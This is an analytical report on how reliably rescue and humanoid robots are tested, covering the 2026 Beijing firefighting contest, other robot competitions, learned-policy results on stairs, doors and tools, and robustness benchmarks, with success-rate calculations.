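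A fire service that wants to know whether a robot still climbs 40° stairs after a software update needs the same stairs every time. But success on a lane that the team has copied in its workshop is weak evidence that the robot can climb a staircase nobody has measured. The evidence is especially weak for a learned policy, because its developers could train it on thousands of simulated copies of the lane. RoboCupRescue keeps only a small part of its arena unfamiliar. Teams may map the lanes in advance, even for the final, but they may not map the maze, which the organisers can rearrange between trials.

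Copies of a test may not give the same results either. Norton (2025), in *Robotics Standards and Performance Measurement*, cites an experiment in which two laboratories ran five learning methods on supposedly identical tasks, including pouring and zipping, and got results that differed by about 20%. Driving over timber blocks may be easier to reproduce than zipping, but the experiment gives buyers reason to be careful when comparing learned robots tested at different sites.

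The ASTM standards are also written for robots with a human operator. The new rotation standard covers "remotely operated ground robots" and treats autonomy as a possible aid. Most of the evidence from these tests therefore probably describes robots and operators together. A developer could test a learned policy without an operator, using the same repetitions and calculations, but it would not be fair to compare the results with existing ones for operator-driven robots.

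### Tests for legged and humanoid robots

Many of these tests suit legged robots as well as tracked ones. Norton, who also studied the operators at the DRC, lists ASTM's mobility, dexterity, sensing, endurance and mapping tests as applicable to humanoids. NIST also has a newer terrain for legged robots, made of stacked crates. It designed this terrain for the DRC, but the robots there were too big and heavy for the crates, so the organisers used concrete blocks instead.

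Team Dynamics won RoboCupRescue in 2026 with a legged robot, according to its university, FH Upper Austria. That year's rules include an award for the best two-legged robot, although their 80 kg weight limit would have excluded the 201 kg CHIMP. The league is also preparing a separate contest with a standard robot, which would remove hardware differences between teams, as LAGR did.

Standards for balance are less advanced, even though falls were one of the main problems at the DRC. ASTM International's *Subcommittee F45.06 on Legged Robot Systems* lists no active standards and one proposal, a test of how well a robot copes with a push. ASTM began work on it in June 2023, and ASTM International's *New Test Methods for Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robots* (2023) gives the lack of an existing standard in this area as the reason.

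Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Standardized Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robot Locomotion with Linear Impactor* that researchers have for decades tested balance by shoving and kicking robots, poking them with sticks and swinging balls at them. Kicks vary from person to person, so a robot that stays up in one laboratory's video may not be steadier than one that falls in another's. Weng and colleagues propose using a machine to deliver the push, which would let testers repeat the same push many times and then increase it until the robot falls, much as NIST raises its targets in steps.

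Some existing standards don't work on humanoids. ISO 9283, an international standard from 1998, is used to measure how closely an industrial robot arm returns to the same position. Norton shows that repeated tests of a humanoid, the Unitree G1, gave inconsistent results under this procedure. Unlike an industrial arm, which is bolted down, a humanoid has to keep its balance as it reaches, so its hand may start from a slightly different place each time. The G1 was running a custom controller, and a better one might have been steadier. But if the results change from one session to the next, a buyer can't rely on a precision figure from a single session, however many repetitions it included.

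## Emergency-response contests for humanoid robots in 2025 and 2026

On 16 and 17 August 2026, as part of the second World Humanoid Robot Games, 23 teams sent humanoid robots into a mock emergency at a Beijing fire brigade, where they had to find hazardous materials, close valves and put out a real fire. This is the recent contest most similar to the DRC. The first Games set their practical events in factories, hospitals and hotels, according to the official rulebook, 2025世界人形机器人运动会组委会's *2025世界人形机器人运动会比赛规则（第一批）* (2025).

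Most public information about the firefighting event comes from Chinese state and party newspapers and the entrants they interviewed. These newspapers reported failures as well as medals, so their accounts of the results are fairly believable. Entrants' explanations of why their own robots succeeded deserve more caution.

### Three jobs in 30 minutes

Sun (2026) describes the three jobs in *23 humanoid robot teams compete in firefighting missions at 2nd WHRG*, a report for the state-run Global Times. A robot first had to find two randomly placed, simulated hazardous substances and send back pictures identifying them. It then had to find and close three open valves of different types, chosen at random. Finally, it had to locate the fire, find an extinguisher and spray until the fire was out.

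*人形机器人化身“应急抢险员”* (2026), from the city's party newspaper 北京日报, describes the course in more detail. White boards formed a winding path around a heap of bricks and timber. A judge had to approve each task before the robot could start the next, and robots lost points for hitting a board or leaving the marked area. Labelled cardboard boxes represented the hazardous substances, and most robots found them without much trouble.

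The valve task was a clear advance on the DRC Finals, where every robot turned one hand-wheel of published size. In Beijing, a robot or its operator had to work out which valves were open and handle several types. This partly answers Erik Sofge's complaint that the DRC's robots never had to search for a leak. If the teams had practised on every type in the organisers' stock, though, the random choice only changed which familiar valve a robot had to handle, and where.

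Random choices also make a contest less fair. One robot might have drawn three easy valves and the next robot three awkward ones. Such luck would largely even out over ten runs, but the teams seem to have had only one each. Even at one run each, the 23 half-hour runs add up to eleven and a half hours.

### Three finishers out of 12

Twelve teams ran on the Sunday, and three of them completed all three jobs. The other 11 presumably ran on the Monday. 北京日报 reports only that, over the two days, not many robots got as far as putting out the fire.

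Three finishers out of 12 is the average result if every robot has a one-in-four chance of finishing, but it is also the result if three robots always finish and nine never do. The count alone therefore doesn't show that a typical robot has a 25% success rate. A fire service would want one of the three dependable robots in the second case and none of the robots in the first, but it would need repeat runs to tell the two cases apart.

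The robots' athletic results are no substitute for results in emergency tasks. *赛场照见人形机器人新跨越* (孙 and 华, 2026), published in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, reports that a robot called Tiangong ran 100 metres in 8.85 seconds at the same Games, faster than Usain Bolt's record. In the firefighting event, the Tiangong team's robot completed one of three jobs. The two robots may have been different models, but the contrast is still instructive because a running track is flat and the same every time. Jin Chenran, who represented the firefighting team, told 孙 that the team could learn from asking why the robot failed to recognise an object and why its planning software chose a wrong path.

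### Rain, sunlight and flames

Rain and changing light affected the robots' cameras during the event. Yang Liqi of UniX AI, which entered the contest, gave these conditions as one reason several teams failed to finish on the Sunday morning. Other entrants said bright sun and the flames made it harder for operators, who steered by the cameras, to work in virtual-reality (VR) headsets.

Running the event outdoors was useful because a real fire can break out in the rain. But the organisers did not control the weather, so a team that ran when it was dry may have had an easier test than one that ran in a shower. Nobody can tell from the results how many of the nine unsuccessful teams would have finished on a dry day.

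A common baseline, as in LAGR, would have helped. The organisers could have sent one reference robot round the course every few hours. If it had finished in the dry and failed in the rain, readers would have had at least a rough idea of how much the weather affected performance.

### Trouble with the extinguisher

A Beijing Daily (北京日报) reporter watched one robot crouch beside the fire extinguisher and reach for the handle several times without lifting it. Its swinging hand then knocked the extinguisher over, and the attempt failed. UniX AI's robot needed two tries to line up its hand but completed the course within the time limit.

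Yang explained that the team had programmed the robot to make up to three attempts with the extinguisher and to stop as soon as it saw white smoke. Many DRC teams had only one plan for each task, so this simple routine is an improvement. If each attempt works 60% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of three works is

1 − 0.4^3 = 94%

Retrying helps much less if every attempt fails for the same reason, such as glare on the handle, and it may not help at all once the extinguisher is on the ground. The check for white smoke could also mislead the robot, because some materials give off white smoke as they burn, so the robot might stop while the fire was still burning.

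In *23 Humanoid Robot Teams Test Firefighting Skills*, an article for the trade site eWeek, Laurente-Ticong argues that recovery may become one of the more revealing measures of progress in humanoids. The organisers could easily have measured it by having a judge who was already watching the robot's hand record the number of tries.

### A hook instead of a hand

The gold medal went to the G2, a robot from the Shanghai company AgiBot that has two arms on a wheeled base. Its technicians explained their method in 紫牛新闻's *消防应急，图书馆整理…世界人形机器人运动会开赛，来看机器人如何拿金牌的* (2026), a Chinese news report. The extinguisher weighed 4.5 to 5 kg, which they said was far more than most humanoid grippers can hold. They attached a hook to the robot's wrist instead of buying a stronger gripper. The robot lifted the extinguisher with the hook and dropped it into a bucket tilted at 20° on its base, so that the base carried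 the weight.

Others besides AgiBot changed their hardware. 王 and 陈 (2026) report in *第二届世界人形机器人运动会丨五指变钳臂！看机器人为了当消防员有多拼* that many robots came with clamp-like hands instead of five-fingered ones.

The hook was good engineering, and a fire service could fit one before its robot left the station. But it replaced gripping a heavy object firmly, one of the hardest parts of the job, with a much easier task. AgiBot's medal is therefore weak evidence of how well the G2 would pick up an extinguisher with its gripper. It is also weak evidence about the software of the teams AgiBot beat, because a robot with an excellent controller and a weak hand would have failed anyway. The solution also depended on knowing the object in advance, since a hook that suits a portable extinguisher might be useless for a hose or a jammed door.

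The organisers could have tested whether the hardware or the controller was at fault by having each robot repeat the job with a dummy extinguisher of the same shape that weighed only 1 kg. A robot that lifted the dummy but not the real one would need a stronger arm or hand. If it dropped both, strength was probably not the main problem, and its developers should look first at how it sees and reaches. Developers need this information to improve a learned policy, though a buyer may only care whether the robot can put out the fire.

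The Games also came close to allowing a fairer comparison of software. In 北京青年报's *第二届世界人形机器人运动会｜“天工”机器人为何能屡破赛事纪录* (2026), the deputy general manager of the Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics, which makes Tiangong, says the centre opened its hardware to universities and companies and joined them in entering more than 60 teams across all the events. If several teams entered one event with the same unmodified robot, differences in their results would reflect software, operators and luck. Making that comparison would require the organisers to publish which robot each team used and how each team had altered it.

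### Half marks for teleoperation

The firefighting event was worth 300 points. Teams could let the robot work autonomously or control it remotely, but remote control could earn at most half the points for each job. Gong Xiao, a member of the organising committee, told 孙 and 华 that the rule was meant to discourage teams from relying on human intervention.

AgiBot's technicians describe the G2's control system for the event as teleoperation. An operator wore VR equipment, and software converted the operator's body movements into the robot's. The robot's arms also gave way slightly on contact, so the operator did not have to avoid every bump. If people controlled the robot throughout, it won the gold medal with at most 150 of 300 points. Assuming that each job was worth 100 points, a robot that completed the first two autonomously would have scored 200 before deductions and would almost certainly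 have won, so the G2's medal would then imply that no robot did this. This may be the most important result of the event, but it is an inference, because the news reports do not include the teams' scores or specify which jobs each robot did autonomously.

The discount was also a weaker incentive than it looks. Take a team whose operators succeed at each job 90% of the time, with one chance at each and no way to continue after a failure. If it uses teleoperation throughout, its average score is

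50 × (0.9 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^3) = 122

An autonomous robot with a success rate of *a* at each job would average

100 × (*a* + *a*^2 + *a*^3)

which exceeds 122 only if *a* is above about 61%. If robots could attempt the three jobs separately, 45% would be enough. The order of the jobs penalises a team for taking risks, because an early failure also loses all the points that follow. A sensible team with a promising but unreliable learned policy would probably have used teleoperation. RoboCupRescue's ratio of 15 to one for driving is a much stronger incentive.

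Discounting points for remotely operated tasks is reasonable in a contest meant to encourage autonomy, but it does not work as a measurement. When an operator closes a valve remotely, the result provides no evidence about a learned policy, so it cannot be counted as half a success for one. A total of 150 also means different things depending on how much of it the robot earned autonomously. Laurente-Ticong makes the related point that buyers need to know when a robot can act independently and when a person remains in control. Separate scores for autonomous and remotely operated tasks would give them that information.

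The same question arises in the Games' other emergency event, in which robots cleared a passage, opened a window and set up a cordon. In *世界人形机器人运动会丨清障排险、开窗布防，机器人挑战多任务应急处置*, 赵, 康 and 钟 (2026) report for the state news agency Xinhua that the organisers scattered office chairs and bins to imitate a disordered room. One entrant told them that such a robot could cut off the power at an accident site by remote operation. Unless the organisers moved the furniture between runs, the room was still a fixed course.

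By contrast, the Games required full autonomy in the 100-metre sprint, a change that Beijing Municipal Government (2026) announced four months before the event. The organisers presumably thought that robots were ready to run without help but not yet to fight fires that way.

### Other contests in China and the United States

| Contest | What was random | Who controlled the robots | Attempts per team |
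|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing firefighting, August 2026 | Position of hazards; choice of valves | Software or operators, with half marks for operators | Apparently one |
| Robot Warrior Challenge, April 2026 | Not reported | Software, operators or pre-set routes | Not reported |
| Robot Warrior Challenge, October 2026 | Not reported | Software or operators, in separate categories | Not reported |
| Guangzhou rescue contest, October 2026 | Not reported | People at a distance | Not reported |
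| US Army xTechHumanoid, September 2026 | Not reported | A mix of AI and people for the winning humanoid | One live event |

E-Town, a technology district in Beijing, held the **Robot Warrior Challenge**, an obstacle contest, twice in 2026. In the April contest, robots had to pass swinging pendulums, cross unstable ground and clear obstacles. Van der Hoeven reports in *Tien Kung 3.0 Wins Robot Warrior Challenge with Fully Autonomous Run* that Tiangong 3.0 (also spelled Tien Kung) won without human intervention, while others relied on manual help or pre-set routes.

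A robot can follow a pre-set route only if its team knows the course, and it may then barely need to sense its surroundings. Tiangong's autonomous run is better evidence of reliability under unfamiliar conditions, although a policy can also be tuned to a course its developers have seen. Moving the obstacles by half a metre between two runs would have shown how much each robot depended on the layout.

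*Beijing to host robotics competition in October*, a Global Times preview (Ma and Zhang, 2026), describes plans for 14 challenges in which humanoids would open doors, handle explosives, shut valves and put out fires. Teams would compete in six categories, one for each combination of control mode and robot type. Separate categories work better than discounting teleoperated successes, because autonomous humanoids compete only against each other and nobody has to decide how large the discount should be. But they also leave few competitors in each category. By late September, 24 teams had registered, an average of four per category, so a robot could win by beating only a few others.

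The organisers also put simulated versions of the 14 tasks online for practice. This helps teams without their own training ground, but it also lets developers train a policy on the test itself, as RoboCupRescue's published lanes do.

The National Safety Emergency Rescue Robot Competition held its final in Guangzhou on 23 October 2026, with 29 teams in two categories, high-rise fires and natural disasters. The entries included robot dogs, drones and demolition robots. *Robotics competition drives emergency response innovation in S China's Guangzhou* (People's Daily Online, 2026), an article on the party newspaper's website, describes a smoke-filled room, a muddy course and a container heated to about 140 °C. Team members directed the robots from a safe distance.

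Failures in the heated container are easier to interpret than failures in Beijing's rain, because organisers can set the same temperature for every team. However, People's Daily Online published no scores or failure counts. Its coverage shows team members changing a robot's cutting tool so that the robot could break through a concrete slab, which should be recorded as an intervention in a reliability test.

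**US Army.** The Army chose the finalists for its xTechHumanoid competition from companies' five-page proposals for either a whole humanoid or a part of one, and the finalists then took part in a single live event before a panel of military experts (Hepburn, 2025, *xTechHumanoid competition militarizes humanoid technology for Soldiers*, on the Army's website). The Army received 103 proposals and chose ten finalists. Nine of them demonstrated their technology at a Marine Corps base in Virginia in September 2026, according to InternetUA's *Військові США обрали найкращих бойових роботів-гуманоїдів* (2026), which relays the Army's announcement.

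Only one of the five winners, Alex, was a complete robot. It was built by IHMC, which came second at the DRC Finals. TechSpot's *US Army backs humanoid robot with ballistic protection for future battlefield missions* (2026) reports that the others were two power systems, a set of fingertip sensors and a software package. The panel could not use a success rate to rank a battery against a humanoid, so it had to rely on judgement. This suits the Army's stated aim of surveying what industry could offer.

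Robert Griffin, a senior researcher at IHMC, told Terrill (2026), in *US Army competition explores military uses for humanoid robots*, that each of the competition's requirements was beyond what is currently possible. He said no robot can run at 28 miles an hour with a 50-pound load and keep going for 24 hours. Griffin's team won, so he had no loss to excuse. If such a requirement were the pass mark, every robot would fail, and the test could not distinguish between them.

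The Massachusetts company Aptima, a finalist that did not win, was working on software meant to let a humanoid free a trapped foot or recover from a slip without human help, a problem that matters for any disaster robot. Aptima trained the software by reinforcement learning in thousands of simulations at once. In *Army xTechHumanoid Competition Highlights Aptima's Fully Autonomous Robot Mobility Research* (2026), its engineer Jordan Coker still placed it at the experimental or prototype stage. To measure how often such software works, which a single demonstration for a panel cannot show, the Army could trap the robot's foot 30 times in ways that the simulations had not included and count how often it got free.

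### Harder tests, thinner records

The Beijing firefighting event tested robots under unfamiliar conditions better than the DRC Finals did in several ways. Its robots faced valves chosen at random, and they lost points for collisions, which mostly went unpenalised under the DRC's all-or-nothing completion rules. Teleoperation earned half marks, which rightly gave the operator's work less credit than the robot's.

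The DRC left a much better record than the Beijing contest. DARPA published every team's points and finishing time. *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (2017) adds observations of the operators at work, so people can still argue, more than ten years later, about which failures were the operators' fault. The news coverage of Beijing gives a count of finishers for one of the two days, a gold medallist and a few anecdotes. It does not establish whether the winning robot did any of the work by itself.

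## Learned robots on stairs, rubble, doors, valves, tools and vehicles

Research papers on learned policies are usually clearer than coverage of the Beijing contest about how much a robot did by itself, and the better ones also report the number of trials. Their results suggest that the DRC's stairs would no longer distinguish between the best robots, but that a door still would. There is little evidence on valves, cutting tools and vehicles. Developers generally ran the tests in these papers themselves, on equipment they had chosen, and in Learning Locomotion, behaviours that worked in developers' laboratories often failed at DARPA's test site.

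### Learning in simulation

Most of these policies learned by trial and error in a simulator. In *SSR*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 4,096 simulated copies of a humanoid, the AgiBot X2, on a single graphics card. Each copy earned rewards for behavior such as walking at the commanded speed or landing with the whole foot supported. The terrain got harder as the copies improved, with the step height of the stairs rising from 5 cm to 20 cm. Developers of such policies then load the finished network onto a real robot, often without further training.

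No simulator matches a real robot exactly, so developers randomise the simulated physics. One simulated robot may have slippery feet, another a heavier body or a longer delay between sensing and moving. A policy that works across the whole range has a fair chance of working on the real robot, whose friction and delays probably fall within it. *Real-World Humanoid Locomotion with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that randomising the robot's dynamics, the terrain and the delay together gave good results on hardware. Before the hardware tests, the team ran its policies in a second, more accurate simulator to reject unsafe ones.

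This approach worked for walking sooner than for handling objects, probably because contact between a foot and the ground is simpler to simulate and a robot can often correct a slightly bad step with the next one. Fingers touch an object at many small points, and a small error in the simulated friction can change whether the object slips. The object may also have moving parts, such as a latch or a screw thread. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation Skills from Imperfect Simulations* (2025) deals with this by training a robot hand on simplified objects, such as a nut with eight or twelve sides in place of a screwdriver handle. *AGILE* (2026), a workflow for training humanoids, lists errors in modelling motors and contact among the main causes of failure during development.

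Rewards for handling objects are also harder to design. A robot learning to walk can learn a lot from falling over, but one learning to open a door may never grasp and turn the handle by chance. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) call current methods "brittle and task-specific" because engineers have to design rewards, training stages and demonstrations for each new task. Much of the effort that DRC teams spent writing robot behaviour by hand now goes into designing the training.

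### Stairs

In *STEP*, Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested the Noetix E1, a humanoid with 23 joints, 20 times on each of five tasks. The robot succeeded in 98 of the 100 trials, and nobody helped it during a crossing. Yu and colleagues also ran 20 trials per task.

| Task | Lyu and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stairs | 20/20, with 20 cm steps | 20/20 up and 20/20 down, with 15 cm steps |
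| Stairs, walking backwards | 20/20, with 15 cm steps | No trials reported |
| Stepping stones | 20/20 | No trials reported |
| Platform | 20/20 at 40 cm | 20/20 at 40 cm; 19/20 at 45 cm |
| Gap | 18/20 at 70 cm | 19/20 at 80 cm; 17/20 at 90 cm |

In a smaller test, *World-Model-Augmented Visual Locomotion for Humanoids on Foothold-Constrained Terrain* (2026) reports 37 successes in 40 trials, including nine out of ten on stairs.

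A robot could climb the DRC's four steps, each 17.8 cm high, once per run, with one run on each of two days. A robot with a true success rate of 95% would succeed on both days 90% of the time, and one with a rate of 99% would do so 98% of the time, so their results would usually be the same. Even 20 trials are too few to distinguish them reliably, because the weaker robot would succeed in all 20 trials 36% of the time. Twenty successes in 20 trials give a one-sided 95% lower confidence bound of 86% on the true success rate.

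Harder stairs can still reveal differences between robot controllers. *StairMaster* (2026) tested a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, on hollow stairs, which have no vertical boards between the steps. At an incline of 37°, the new policy succeeded in 28 of 30 trials and the robot's built-in controller in 14. At 55°, the new policy succeeded in 19 of 30 and the built-in controller in none.

A robot can also get a perfect score on ordinary stairs with little help from its camera. Lyu and colleagues' robot went up and down stairs backwards, although its camera could not see the steps behind it. When the team froze the camera image in simulation, the policy still climbed stairs in every trial and descended them in 84.5%, but it failed every time on gaps and stepping stones. Regular stairs are predictable enough for a robot to manage largely by feel, so tests on broken ground would show more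 about what happens when a camera fails inside a damaged building.

The stairs in these tests were also familiar in height. Lyu and colleagues trained on simulated steps from 5 to 25 cm high, and the real 20 cm step was well within that range. Yu and colleagues tested their robot beyond its training range, on a 45 cm platform and a 90 cm gap, after training it on platforms up to 40 cm and gaps up to 80 cm. It succeeded in 36 of 40 trials at the new sizes, compared with 39 of 40 at the largest training sizes. This is encouraging evidence about changes in the size of known obstacles, but not about new kinds of obstacle.

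People still had a role in these experiments. Both policies take a speed and direction as inputs, so a person or another program has to choose the route. At the DRC, operators often placed individual footsteps. The learned policies control foot placement automatically, and they seem close to having solved it on ordinary stairs.

### Rubble and rough ground

No one seems to have published a success rate for a learned humanoid on loose debris like the timber and pipes at the DRC Finals. Stepping stones test similar skills to the DRC's tilted blocks, but unlike loose debris, they stay still when a robot steps on them. Yu and colleagues show their robot crossing movable pallets, perforated metal grids and a slippery trolley, none of which appeared in its training. They give no trial counts for these surfaces, so we can't tell how often the robot would succeed.

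The same robot also walked 1.3 km through an industrial park in 40 minutes, over stairs, platforms, grass and rough ground, without a reset or misstep. This is only one run, but it is a long one. If failures occur at random, a robot that fails once every *m* minutes on average has a chance of

*e*^(−40/*m*)

of lasting 40 minutes. This equals 5% when *m* is about 13, so at 95% confidence the run shows only that the robot goes more than 13 minutes between failures on ground like this. That is a useful result for a short inspection, but far from the 1,000 hours that Jacoff says nuclear clean-up companies need.

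*FastStair* (2026) reports that the humanoid LimX Oli ran up 33 steps of the Canton Tower in 12 seconds. The run shows that a learned controller can climb stairs much faster than the DRC robots did, but a buyer would need repeated runs at that pace to know how speed affects the risk of falling.

### Doors

The best published result for a humanoid opening real doors with a learned policy seems to be in *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer* (Xue, He and colleagues, 2025). The policy, DoorMan, controls a Unitree G1 humanoid using an ordinary colour camera and readings from the robot's joints. It succeeded 83% of the time on real doors that were not in its training data. The doors had levers or push bars, and some opened towards the robot.

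The team trained DoorMan entirely in simulation:

1. A "teacher" network learned to open doors with access to information that a real robot lacks, such as the exact position of the handle. The developers divided the task into six stages, from walking up to the door to passing through it, and wrote rewards for each.
2. A "student" network learned to imitate the teacher from camera images.
3. The student then practised by itself, with a reward mainly for getting through the door. This taught it things the teacher had never needed to do, such as keeping the handle in view.

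The simulated doors varied in size, weight, handle type, hinge stiffness, colour and lighting. In simulated tests, a policy trained without the visual variation got through 5–20% of unseen doors, compared with 81–86% for the full version. To help the teacher explore, the simulator saved snapshots of the robot partway through the task and started some later attempts from them. Without these snapshots, training failed because early attempts to grasp the handle mostly earned penalties, so the teacher learned not to try.

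Experts steering the same robot with virtual-reality equipment succeeded 80% of the time, and people with less than a day's experience succeeded 60% of the time. DoorMan was also 23–32% faster than the two groups. Xue and colleagues do not state in the text how many real-world trials these percentages are based on. If DoorMan's 83% meant 25 successes in 30 trials, the lower bound on its true success rate would be 68%, and for 83 in 100 it would be 76%. Reliably telling 83% from 80% would take about 2,600 trials of each, so it is safer to say that DoorMan matched the experts than that it beat them, though its lead over the novices may well be real.

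At the DRC Finals, robots that had to balance failed in 20% of their attempts at the door, even though the door was of the easiest type and skilled operators helped. DoorMan failed at a similar rate, 17%, on harder doors and without an operator, which is progress. However, it always started one metre from the door and roughly facing it, so it didn't have to find the door first. Its failure rate is also high enough that door tests can still distinguish better systems from worse ones.

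DoorMan ran on a desktop computer rather than on the robot, according to *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots*. That setup would have worked at the DRC's door, where the radio link stayed fully open. Further inside, video could get out only in one-second bursts, so a policy that needs a steady stream of images would probably have stalled. A fair test in a building with poor reception would require an onboard computer.

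### Valves and power tools

Nobody seems to have published a success rate for a learned policy that turns an industrial valve on a real robot. *Robotic Valve Turning* (2026) calls accurate valve turning a benchmark task because many industries need it, including oil, gas and nuclear power. Its own method uses torque feedback to correct a misaligned grip, apparently without learning. In a demonstration described in *SPIRIT* (2026), a robot grasps the handle of a real industrial valve, turns it and lets go, but a person shares control.

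Today's learned policies may well be able to turn a round hand-wheel of known size, but finding and gripping a valve in an unexpected place could be much harder. In the underwater benchmark *WasserMan* (2026), the learned policy failed every time when the hatch was shifted, although a reference controller could still open it.

Nor does there seem to be a published test of a learned policy on the DRC's wall task, cutting a circle out of drywall. The closest evidence comes from *From Grasps to Dexterity* (2026), in which a robot hand used a syringe, a spray bottle and scissors. The policy first learned from a large set of grasps and then from 50 demonstrations. The researchers ran 18 trials with each tool and recorded how far the robot got:

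| Stage reached | Spray bottle | Average of the three tools |
|---|---|---|
| Grasped the tool | 16/18 | 78% |
| Aligned it | 15/18 | 67% |
| Operated it | 7/18 | 41% |

The spray bottle is the best stand-in for a drill because both have a trigger. The robot nearly always picked up the bottle and aligned it, but in more than half of those trials it failed to squeeze the trigger. Trigger-squeezing was also the reason WPI-CMU and MIT adopted their two-handed drill method in 2015. Drilling would be harder than spraying because the robot would also have to keep its grip while the tool vibrated and pushed back.

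Recording each stage shows developers what to work on, but a robot can perform every movement and still fail the task. In *DAPPT* (2026), a real hand trained in simulation made a successful scooping motion in all 20 trials but scooped up enough material in only 14. DARPA was therefore right to judge the wall task by whether any of the circle remained.

The robot did not have to walk in either of these experiments. When *HumanoidToolBench* (2026) added body movement to tool use, success fell for every policy that had managed the stationary version. One policy's success rate at retrieving a ball dropped from 57% to 45%. A DRC robot had to stand, reach and cut at the same time, so most learned policies would probably still fail the wall task, and the rest would probably differ in how well they did.

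### Driving and getting out

There is even less evidence on vehicles. *Toward Autonomous Driving by Musculoskeletal Humanoids* (2024) describes a humanoid that sat in a car and operated its controls with both arms. The researchers had not yet combined their separate programs for turning the key, pulling the handbrake, looking around, pressing the accelerator and steering. They left getting into the car to future work and noted that there was no standard measure of how well a robot drives. No more recent work seems to report a success rate for a learned humanoid driving a vehicle or climbing out of one.

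This may reflect a lack of interest more than difficulty. Self-driving vehicles do not need a robot driver, so few laboratories have a reason to work on the problem. Egress still matters, because a robot that arrives in a vehicle has to get out. It combines tight spaces, contact with the arms and legs, and a drop to the ground. Learned walking policies get little training in this, and Yu and colleagues say they have not explored contact with the upper body. Egress was probably one of the hardest tasks in 2015, and testing it would still be informative.

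### A whole course

No learned system seems to have gone through a door, turned a valve, used a power tool and climbed stairs in one run without help. *Humanoid Horizon* (2026) calls autonomous humanoid work of this length "still nascent". It gives two reasons that concern training: a network tends to forget earlier skills as it learns later ones, and it drifts towards the parts of the task that earn easy rewards.

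The best measured result for a sequence covers only terrain. In *RPL*, Zhang, Seo and colleagues (2026) trained a separate expert policy for each type of ground, then trained a single network to imitate them all from camera images. They sent a Unitree G1 back and forth across a 50-metre course of slopes, narrow stairs and stepping stones, and ended the trial at any misstep. The robot completed 6 of 10 trials, half of them with a 2 kg load. Two failures happened on the stones, one on the stairs, and one when the swinging load upset the robot's balance. A person teleoperated the robot's arms to pick up the load.

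In simulation, the policy completed the course in all ten trials in each direction. The simulated course was slightly different and the real trials seem to have been longer, so the simulator's inaccuracies are not the only possible cause of the gap between simulated and real results. Length alone may explain much of that gap. A robot that clears each obstacle 98% of the time, as Lyu and colleagues' did on average, would clear 25 in a row only 60% of the time.

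Zhang and colleagues also trained networks without one or both of two techniques, one of which hides the edges of the camera images to prepare the robot for stairs narrower than those in training. These networks imitated the experts about as accurately during training as those trained with both, but completed at most two of ten simulated runs in either direction. Developers therefore cannot rely on a good training score to predict how a policy will do on the course.

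Longer demonstrations with more varied actions are weaker evidence. In *HDMI* (2025), a humanoid climbed a staircase, bowed, sat down, waved, jumped off and walked back. It completed the sequence three times in a row, which gives a lower bound of 37% on its success rate. People occasionally supported its back because the stairs were risky, so the runs would not count as unaided successes. *Humanoid Hanoi* (2026), in which a robot moves boxes between three stacks, also found in simulation that success on single skills overstates success on the whole task.

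### How second chances change the sum

Published rates for single tasks give a rough idea of what a mixed course would be like. Suppose that one robot had a 98% chance on stairs and on rough ground, DoorMan's 83% on doors, and the 41% average for operating a hand tool. These figures come from different robots, and the tool figure does not include cutting anything. If the tasks were independent, the chance of completing all four would be

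0.98 × 0.98 × 0.83 × 0.41 = 33%

This calculation gives the robot only one try at each task. Let *p* be its chance of success on one try, and *r* the share of failures that leave it able to try again. If it keeps trying and each try is equally likely to work, its chance of eventually succeeding is

*p* / (1 − (1 − *p*)*r*)

Applying this to all four tasks changes the result dramatically:

| Share of failures that leave the robot able to try again | Chance of completing all four tasks |
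|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| Half | 52% |
| Nine in ten | 85% |

Better recovery could therefore help a mission as much as large improvements in first-time success, especially with tools. A robot that misses a trigger can usually squeeze again until time runs out. But repeated tries may all fail for the same reason, as with the extinguisher in Beijing, so the true figures would probably be lower than those in the table.

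Recovery is also harder on stairs, where a failure often means a fall. *TeleGate* (2026) reports that a Unitree G1 succeeded in five of six fall-recovery trials, but it was following a teleoperator's movements and did not have to decide how to get up. Zhang and colleagues ended each trial at the first misstep, so their result of six in ten counts a stumble as a failure even if the robot could have recovered and finished the course. A rescue team might be satisfied with such a run.

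## Robustness tests built for learned robot policies

When a policy opens 83% of doors or crosses 98% of obstacles, it does so under conditions its developers chose. Researchers now change such conditions on purpose and measure how far success falls, though mostly in tabletop tasks and simulated kitchens. At the DRC Finals, each robot attempted one course on two days, so nobody could tell how much poorer light or a valve 10 cm further left would have hurt its performance.

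### Changing one factor at a time

Many developers report results on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks in which a robot arm follows a written instruction. The best policies now succeed more than 98% of the time. But Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026), in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, point out that LIBERO places objects in fixed regions only 2 to 5 cm wide. A policy can therefore do well by learning where to reach for each instruction, without learning to recognise the object.

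Two research groups published harder versions of the LIBERO benchmark in 2025. One of them, LIBERO-Plus, tests seven kinds of change separately. Fan, Diao and colleagues (2026) list results in *From Pixels to Actions* for several vision-language-action models, including their own NEO-VLA and Physical Intelligence's π0 and its successor, π0.5.

| What changes in LIBERO-Plus | π0 | π0.5 | NEO-VLA |
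|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 13.8% | 78.4% | 94.5% |
| Robot's starting pose | 6.0% | 73.6% | 72.6% |
| Wording of the instruction | 58.8% | 80.8% | 91.7% |
| Lighting | 85.0% | 96.2% | 96.2% |
| Background | 81.4% | 94.1% | 96.6% |
| Image noise | 79.0% | 89.0% | 96.9% |
| Layout of objects | 68.9% | 84.5% | 82.4% |
| Total | 53.6% | 84.4% | 89.7% |

Changes in lighting or background lower success rates only slightly. π0 almost always fails when the camera is moved or the robot starts in a different pose, while π0.5 succeeds about three-quarters of the time under either change. NEO-VLA has the best total of the three, but π0.5 is slightly ahead on starting pose and layout, which may matter more to a buyer whose camera is fixed in place. Fan and colleagues warn that simulator versions, camera set-ups and training data differ between papers, so small gaps in such tables mean little.

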